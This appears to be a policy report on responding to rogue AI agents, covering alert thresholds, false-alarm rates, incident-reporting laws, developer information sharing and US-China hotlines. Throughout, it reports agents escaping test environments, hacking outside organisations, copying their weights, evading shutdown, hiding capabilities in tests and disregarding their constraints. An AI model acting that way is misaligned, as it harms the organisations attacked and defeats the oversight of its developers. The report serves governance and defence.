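In July 2025, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation. This was partly due to a lack of agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. For models whose weights anyone can download, there might be no monitoring at all.

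Definitions were also part of the problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, November 2025) pointed out that policymakers had to act without a shared, usable meaning of "loss of control", although the term already appeared in laws, bills and company policies. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, one US Senate bill covers AI systems that merely operate beyond their intended scope. Nearly every agent incident of 2026 would have set off an emergency trigger with that wording.

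RAND's finding predates those incidents, and individual developers may have set thresholds since. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI said on 16 September 2026 that it would report and investigate cases in which its AI acts against human intentions. But it could do both weeks after the event, so this promise would not by itself produce a timely declaration of an emergency.

Even if each company had good thresholds of its own, a joint response would still lack the common threshold it needs. If one developer's "critical" is another's "moderate", the cloud provider's duty officer can't tell how urgently to respond. Participants in NIST's workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in European crisis exercises put thresholds agreed in advance among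 their priorities.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose developers review 100,000 episodes of agent behaviour, and exactly one is a true emergency. Their detector catches 99% of true emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other episodes. It will almost certainly flag the real emergency, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of episodes correctly.

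Most alarms would be false, mainly because emergencies are rare. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave about 10 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 11 would be real.

A second check helps more. If every alarm went through a separate test with the same error rates as the first, only 0.1 false alarms would pass both on average, and the true emergency would pass both 98% of the time. An alarm that passed both would be real about nine times in ten. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two monitors that read the same logs may well both raise an alarm over the same harmless oddity, so the second check should preferably use another company's records.

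Checking also takes time. If one team needs an hour for each alarm and all 101 are waiting in random order, the team will take about two days on average to reach the real one. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. If the alarms instead arrive evenly over a month, the team gets three or four a day and can check each one promptly. So for a live arrangement, the number of alarms per day matters more than the total.

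AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) explains that these include unsuccessful attempts to get past safeguards, and that some come from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. According to Free Press Journal, the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small failure rate can produce such a total.

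Someone has already identified these episodes as problematic, so they are closer to the alarms in the illustration than to the 100,000, and there are hundreds of times as many of them as there are alarms. An arrangement that treated all problematic behaviour as a possible emergency would be overwhelmed.

*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three hacks of outside organisations, a narrower category, in more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Over that many runs, the illustrative detector would raise about 141 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 50 would be real. Arguably, none of the three cases needed more than a phone call to the victim, so true emergencies must be rarer still.

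### Harm, capability or loss of control

A trigger based on harm is the easiest to defend, since few people will object to declaring an emergency when the electricity is off. But harm comes late, and the victim may not notice it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached after its review had not detected the activity until the company told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A rogue AI that copied itself quietly might cause no visible harm until it was too widespread to stop. The trigger could also fire too often, because criminals and ordinary software faults cause many outages.

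A capability trigger would fire when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server during a test. This could give months of warning. But the ability doesn't go away after the alert, so the trigger would keep firing for that model and soon for its competitors. It can also fire too late, or never, if the model behaves differently in tests or hides what it can do.

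The remaining option is to use loss of contact or control as the trigger, for example when an agent carries on after the operator orders it to stop, the monitors stop reporting, or the developer can't say where all the copies are running. This doesn't require anyone to know what the AI intends. In OpenAI's September incident, the trigger would have fired as soon as the automatic stop failed, more than two hours before staff ended the run. But it would also fire whenever a cable broke or a monitoring program crashed. And it would fire too late if the operator wrongly believed it was in control, for example because it had overlooked a version of the model, as OpenAI did in July.

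A sensible rule might be to declare an emergency when an attempt to stop the agent has failed and there is evidence that it has reached somebody else's systems. Faults such as broken cables and crashed monitors would rarely meet both conditions, and the parties would not have to wait for harm. The rule would still miss an AI that had deceived its operator, so the parties should also be able to declare an emergency on other evidence.

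### Watch, warning, emergency

A graded alert makes the choice easier because the parties don't need a single threshold that is both early and reliable. The table outlines one possible version.

| Level | Enough evidence | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A model shows a dangerous capability, or one party sees a sign it can't explain | Named contacts compare logs |
| Warning | A second party's records confirm that an agent has reached outside systems | Everyone who may have to act hears of it and prepares |
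| Emergency | The operator can't stop the agent or account for its copies, and outside systems are at risk | The joint response |

The evidence needed for each alert level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *B* be the loss that a timely response would prevent, *C* the loss that raising the alert would cause, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. Raising the alert is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*B*. If *B* is 1,000, a watch with a *C* of 1 is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%, so the 1-in-100 alarm easily qualifies. An emergency that interrupts cloud services and has a *C* of 500 needs a probability above 50%, which the alarm reaches only after the second check.

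These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *B* for a rogue AI with much confidence. Someone who thinks the potential loss is far greater will want to declare an emergency on much weaker evidence. But people who disagree about the size of the loss could still agree on a watch that takes few resources.

A fast attack could leave no time to move through the alert levels one by one, so officials must be free to declare an emergency immediately. Levels also make it tempting to wait, since it is more comfortable to call something a warning and look again tomorrow. The parties could agree that a warning becomes an emergency after, say, two hours unless somebody produces evidence to cancel it. That would work only if there were enough staff to clear false alarms in time. A watch also needs an expiry date, because people soon stop paying attention to a permanent one.

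### Who declares

The arrangement should name the person or body that declares an emergency, and a deputy who can be reached at any hour. Confusion would be even more likely among several companies and governments than it was among OpenAI's staff in September.

None of the obvious candidates for declaring an emergency is ideal. The developer has the best evidence, but a declaration would make its failure public and could interrupt its business. The company under attack has strong reasons to call for help but may not know that an AI is involved. An AI safety institute has less commercial interest in the decision but depends on the companies for evidence. Governments may also suspect that a rival's declaration is a pretext for gaining access to their data centres.

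National systems also differ. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and in September 2025 one of its standards committees issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. A Chinese official could presumably build on existing disaster procedures, whereas American guidance is voluntary and leaves most decisions to the developer. Each country would have to tell the other in advance which of its officials can declare an emergency.

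Under one workable arrangement, any party can issue a watch on its own evidence, a warning requires records from a second party, and only a small duty panel drawn from the companies and governments involved can declare an emergency. The panel can use a fairly low threshold because a declaration starts the joint response without committing anyone to a particular measure.

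## Reporting and sharing incidents

The parties to a joint response can act only on what they have been told. People now share information about AI incidents through three main channels.

| Route | What it carries | Who receives it | How fast | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Reports of incidents that meet a legal definition | State agencies in the US; the AI Office or national regulators in the EU | 24 hours to 15 days | Law in California and the EU, and in New York from 2027 |
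| Developer to developer | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Continuously, with no published deadline | Voluntary agreement |
| Safety institute to safety institute | Mainly test methods and results | Members of an international network | No fixed deadline | None |

None of these routes leads directly to the company under attack. In the running example, the electricity company might not hear from the developer even if the developer filed every report on time.

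### Deadlines in the law

California's SB 53 was the first of the American state laws to take effect. Its reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, says a developer of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

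New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An earlier version of the Act would have covered only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When the governor signed the Act in December 2025, her office said the deadline for reporting incidents was 72 hours.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
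|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Access to or theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
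| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Enacted; main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
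| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The model's involvement in serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | In use by the companies that signed it |

Few other countries have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

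The reporting triggers are a bigger problem than the deadlines. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to those that cause harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the final text, the category covering stolen model weights does not require a developer to report a theft until somebody is hurt.

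Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that only California's deception clause applies without confirmed harm. But the clause exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face shows gaps in the reporting triggers. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Mission Local reported that state lawmakers have also said it is unclear whether AI companies are following SB 53 at all.

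Suppose the agent in the running example is inside the electricity company's control systems, but the power is still on. In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the agent had deceived it. Even the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Under the EU code, a developer would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. The code's wording does not require anyone to be hurt first.

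### Learning afterwards or responding now

A 15-day deadline suits learning from incidents because engineers have time to reconstruct what happened, and regulators can compare their account with other cases. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its issue brief on information sharing that shorter deadlines can produce premature, unreliable reports if the rules assume that a developer has already found the root cause.

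Reports made within two to five days could still help with the later stages of a response, such as looking for dormant copies or warning other companies that have the same weakness, but they would come too late for the early stages. Even a 24-hour deadline is longer than the agents at Hugging Face needed to gain administrator access.

All the fixed deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or confirms something, so they would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner.

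The sensible answer is to set two deadlines. A developer could have one hour to phone in a warning once it has good reason to think an agent has reached outside systems, and several days after that to send a full report. The call would need little detail, so the Forum's concern about premature analysis would mostly not apply.

In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting California's deadline for developers to report incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents they must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

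### The 2025 proposal for a 24-hour regime

Ortega, of Apollo Research, gives the most detailed design for a national system in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes a three-phase legal duty in the United States.

Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results. An incident is any event that weakens one of the claims. If a developer has claimed that its model can't help a novice attack a power station, and finds a novice using it to attack one, the developer reports the event without having to debate how much harm might follow.

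The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. Both sides name contacts in advance. The developer can call an emergency line or send a standard form to a dedicated address, both of which are staffed around the clock. On the form, the developer describes the events so far, their effects and what it has done about them. If the danger is ongoing, the agency coordinates containment among companies and other parts of government.

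Once the danger has passed, the agency may investigate, with access to the model and the developer's records. It can then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it finds.

Ortega borrows each part from industries where an accident could kill thousands of people:

- **Nuclear power:** US plant operators have between 1 and 24 hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, depending on severity, and must keep reporting on whether their protective measures are working. In 2024 one operator reported that a backup containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.
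- **Aviation:** Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board "immediately and by the most expeditious means available". The first notice describes the damage only so far as it is known.
- **Life sciences:** Laboratories that work on genetic engineering have 24 hours to report an organism's escape from containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

His best example of government-led containment is 11 September 2001, when the Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Responses were slower in the nuclear examples. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island began.

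The precedents support early reports of near-misses better than they support the 24-hour figure. An airline knows when a plane has crashed, and a nuclear operator knows which safety systems should be running, but an AI developer may not realise that anything has escaped. The agency also needs people who can use the report, because, as the Forum rightly notes in its brief, a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond.

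Ortega's definition of an incident could nevertheless have helped in 2026. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its agents could not get out of their test environment, the agents its staff found online in late May would have disproved the claim. That would have started the 24-hour clock more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

As written, though, the regime covers only systems the developer has released to the public, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in a test. GovAI's brief recommends extending reporting duties to training, evaluation and internal use, which now looks like the most important amendment. Ortega also concedes that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

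### Washington demands immediate disclosure

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October 2026. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its model had submitted, the Force said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account. The Force also warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the reports named no penalty and no means of checking compliance.

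At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. The process is to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, making it broader than the guidance on control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA released the next day.

Two days after the meeting, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wanted a process that would let companies and agencies identify harm and coordinate their responses, which would suit a live emergency better than an archive of reports.

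On 12 November Michael told the Force about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that on 30 November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and set dates for external auditors and internal controls. The milestones in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* do not include a reporting process.

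The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts that period from the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. Until Michael's process exists, there is no agreement on what "immediately" is counted from or whom a duty officer should call.

A federal process could eventually replace some of the state ones. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal incident reporting and override parts of state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Calling one national number would be quicker than calling several state ones, provided the federal definition of an incident didn't also require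 someone to have been hurt.

### What developers tell each other and the public

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may exchange information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities, including autonomy, that could cause large-scale harm.

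An escaped agent doesn't fit these categories well. It is itself the threat, but the "threats" category covers threats to a model. A member could probably report the agent's abilities as a capability of concern and the loophole it used as a weakness. The agreement lets recipients use the information to detect threats and to improve their incident response plans "in advance", but its list of permitted uses doesn't clearly cover joint action during an incident.

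The membership is still promising. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services as well as building AI, so a warning could reach companies that can switch off the machines an agent has rented. This would work only if the person who receives the warning is allowed to pass it to the cloud division immediately. But the agreement leaves out Chinese developers, smaller cloud providers and most potential victims.

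Outsiders can't easily judge how well the scheme works. The Forum says its first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the scheme's implementation and use as unclear.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a public channel by promising to investigate and report misbehaviour by its models. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. OpenAI published six cases with the announcement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent put files on the internet without asking the user, in order to have a web page to cite.

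Cases like these help other developers look for the same behaviour. But an analyst told CBS News that the process remains internal and voluntary. OpenAI had found the six cases over months.

### What safety institutes can pass on

Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. The network has run joint tests of AI models, and in December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science.

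Institutes can readily exchange test methods, results from joint exercises and anything already public. They can also compare warning signs. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in its tests had acted against real people, another institute testing the same models would have had good reason to want that information the same day.

Other information is harder to share. Developers often give institutes access to unreleased models and details of unpatched weaknesses in confidence, and an institute that passed these on without permission might lose that access. Intelligence agencies may restrict the sharing of information they contributed. An institute also can't order a foreign company to hand over logs, and it may not be able to order a domestic one to either.

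The American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weak position to take part. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. That could bring warnings to senior officials faster, but foreign institutes may wonder who else will read what they send.

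Developers could remove one obstacle by agreeing in advance on a few facts that an institute may forward without asking. These might include the addresses an agent is using, the model family and the name of a duty contact, but not weights, source code or customer data.

### Lawsuits, rivals and copycats

The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to say little about incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details are as useful to someone suing the company as they are for preventing the next incident.

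Companies can be sued over AI incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. An incident report could also show rivals how a company builds and tests its models. Criminals could use it to copy an attack, particularly if other companies have not yet closed the same loophole.

Washington has sent mixed signals about liability. In October the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In November members of the Force urged agencies to limit liability over cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would come forward, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange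 information about digital threats, was due to expire in December.

**Legal protection.** GovAI's brief recommends trying out safe harbours, which shield companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose combining such protection with sanctions for misreporting. Aviation suggests that this can work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU regulation that requires incidents to be reported, protects the people who report them, and requires identifying details to be removed.

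A safe harbour can protect the developer's report or the conduct it describes. If it protects only the report, the electricity company can't use the developer's warning as evidence, but it can still sue using its own logs. If it protects the conduct, the victim may have no claim, and the developer has less reason to build a secure test environment. Protecting only the report is easier to justify, and that protection should lapse if the developer knowingly misleads the recipients or holds back the warning.

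SB 53 gives developers who report incidents only partial protection. It exempts the reports from California's public records law, which helps keep the details from competitors and from people who might copy the incident. But officials may share the reports with other state agencies and the federal government, and the reporting section doesn't give the developer immunity from lawsuits.

A neutral body can collect reports in confidence, remove the names and publish the lessons. NASA does this for the US aviation regulator, and pilots may be more frank because NASA can't fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions.

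For AI, an intermediary would suit reports of near-misses and finished investigations, but not live warnings, because it removes the names and addresses that the cloud provider needs. To protect privacy, *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, which has the same drawback in an emergency.

**Near-miss reporting.** Near-misses usually harm nobody outside the company, so reporting them carries less risk of lawsuits relative to what can be learned. GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory regimes cover near-misses. The Forum would generally leave them to voluntary sharing, since broad duties could produce so many reports that important ones are overlooked. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping it voluntary, but the number of incidents already under review in September supports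 their argument.

Developers could reconcile the two positions by reporting promptly when an agent gets out of its test environment or defeats a shutdown, and sending the rest as monthly counts by type. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar short list of events that warrant escalation before any harm occurs: help with weapons of mass destruction, the removal of model weights and loss of the developer's control. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

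Short lists also have gaps. Gomez and colleagues tested their whole framework on ten incidents. The only one in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy led to an alert, the framework's middle outcome, rather than an international escalation.

There is still little public evidence on whether reporting works. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on published records of how officials received and handled incidents. California's first annual report, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027.

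Fear of lawsuits is a good reason to delay publishing a full account, but a weak one for holding back a warning. The victim may well discover the attack anyway, and a developer that knew and kept quiet would then have a worse case to defend. A warning also needs far less detail than an investigation, because it only has to cover what recipients should look for and what they should do. The developer can explain later whose mistake it was.

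### A first message

California's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. That is enough for a report filed two weeks later, but during an attack the recipient also needs to know how sure the sender is, what to do and when to expect more news.

The message below applies this to the running example, with invented times. The developer phones each recipient before sending the message over a channel the agent can't reach.

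> **URGENT: AI agent outside our control and probably still active**
>
> **Message 1.** Sent 3 March, 14:40 UTC. We will send an update by 15:40 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.
>
> **From:** The developer's duty officer. To verify this message, call the number on your existing contact list.
>
> **Alert level:** Warning. We may ask the duty panel to declare an emergency.
>
> **What we know:** At 13:55 we found that an agent had left its practice network. It has used stolen passwords to run programs on at least three rented machines. The cloud provider's logs confirm this. We ended our test at 14:10, but the machines were still active at 14:30.
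>
> **What we suspect:** The agent is trying to enter the electricity company's control systems. The agent's records contain those systems' addresses, so we think this is likely. It may also have copied its own weights. We have seen a large transfer but do not know what it contained.
>
> **What we do not know:** How many machines it is using, whether other agents have the same passwords, and whether a person is directing it.
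>
> **What else we have done:** We have revoked the agent's own access and begun saving all records.
>
> **Cloud provider:** Please isolate the machines on the attached list, but do not wipe them.
>
> **Electricity company:** Please check for logins from the attached addresses since 09:00 and lock the accounts we have named.
>
> **Everyone else:** Please search for the same addresses and reply by 15:10, even if you find nothing.
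>
> **Handling:** Do not publish the attachments or store them where an AI agent could read them. This account is preliminary and parts of it may be wrong. We are sending it under the arrangement's reporting protections.

The message leaves open the possibility that a person is directing the agent, because the recipients should isolate the machines either way. It gives the basis for each suspicion so that they can weigh it against their own logs, and exact times to help them match the developer's records with theirs. If a recipient replies that it found nothing, the developer learns that the agent probably isn't on that recipient's systems.

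The developer shouldn't wait to send a report until it has filled in every field. If it knows only that an agent has escaped and which address the agent is using, it should send that. If it later finds that a large transfer it reported was a routine backup, its next message should open with the correction, since some recipients may already be shutting down machines because of the earlier report.

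## Hotlines between governments

Suppose the developer in the running example is American and the electricity company is Chinese. The developer's duty officer has a warning ready but probably no phone number for the company. Even if the officer got through, the company's engineers would have little reason to trust an American stranger who asked them to lock accounts on the power grid. The US government could pass the warning to the Chinese government over a hotline, and Chinese officials could take it to the company themselves.

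### What governments could say on the line

The simplest message to send over a hotline is a warning that an agent is loose, with the addresses it is using. Washington could also explain that nobody ordered the attack. It could ask Beijing for help, such as having a Chinese cloud provider isolate some machines without wiping them. If Beijing agreed to let American agents delete copies of the rogue, the two governments could coordinate so that Chinese defenders knew where to expect the American agents.

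A government's denial that it ordered the attack is the hardest message to believe, because a government that had ordered it would send the same one. The denial is more credible if it includes the agent's addresses and the passwords it stole, which a real attacker would be reluctant to hand over because the victim could use them to end the attack. Even these details don't prove the denial is true, since an attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect another.

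The United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union in this way in 1967. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently in error, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leadership over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could check this by watching the aircraft.

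A hotline can't detect an incident, compel a company to hand over its logs or verify what the other side says. It is also too slow for the first minutes of an attack, when an agent can steal a password before a translator has finished reading the warning. The hotline is more useful in the following hours, while the agent is still trying to spread.

### What Washington and Moscow wrote down

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. Their very short memorandum requires each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. An annex specifies teleprinters, with the Americans writing in English and the Soviets in Russian.

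Written messages would suit an AI emergency too. A list of forty network addresses is hard to read out through an interpreter, and a written message leaves a record that engineers can compare with their logs. Delivery to the head of government would suit it less well, because a president would have to forward the list to someone who can act on it.

The memorandum says the link is for emergencies but doesn't define "emergency". The two countries partly filled this gap in September 1971 with an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also do so if warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, and less urgent ones can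 go through diplomats.

Three features of the 1971 text would transfer well to AI:

- The word "unexplained" means that a government has to call before it knows the cause. An AI agreement could likewise require a warning before anyone has established whether a person is directing the agent.
- The country whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to render it harmless. Without a similar duty, a government could report an escaped agent and leave the victim to deal with it.
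- Either side may ask the other for information. This matters for AI because the victim may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold for ownership. Governments own their nuclear weapons and know how many they have, whereas AI agents mostly belong to companies. In 1971, neither government depended on a company to report a missing missile, but a government may now depend on one to report a rogue AI agent.

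### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a hotline between their leaders and the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access in about a third of that time. The two sides could presumably waive the notice period in a crisis, but they would have to use another channel to agree to do so.

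Elmgren and Koh also say that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. President Jiang Zemin did speak to President Bill Clinton after the bombing, but only about a week later. Accounts of the 2001 collision describe American diplomats and officers who couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts for hours, but it is less clear that anyone tried the leaders' hotline.

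Later crises followed a similar pattern. According to Elmgren and Koh, China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. It didn't formally suspend the link either time, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military dialogues to signal displeasure.

This record is discouraging for an AI hotline because the roles would often be the same as in 1999. The caller would be the country whose company had caused the harm, and the injured country might again refuse to answer to show its anger. But Beijing had little practical to gain from answering in 1999, because the bombs had already fallen. During an AI attack, the caller may have the addresses and passwords that the victim needs to stop it, so refusing the call would make the damage worse.

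Military contacts do resume after being cut off. The US and Chinese navies and air forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998. China stopped the meetings in August 2022 in anger over Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest, in Shanghai, overlapped with the leaders' summit in November 2026. Earlier that month, the two militaries held a working group on crisis communication in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

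### From a failed meeting in Geneva to a summit in Shenzhen

The idea of an AI emergency line between the United States and China dates from November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Xi seemed serious about it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Washington publicly said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had objected to American "restrictions and pressure".

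Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both capitals and revived the idea of a hotline. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and neither statement promised a hotline.

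American officials announced plans for an incident line before the US and Chinese leaders met in Washington in September 2026, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Both governments then published nearly identical wording, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due by November. They also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but had not yet built it.

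The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters in a communiqué, but it suggests that the two governments may struggle to agree on what counts as an incident. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it doesn't connect that memorandum with the AI channel.

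**November 2026, Shenzhen.** In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed to a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

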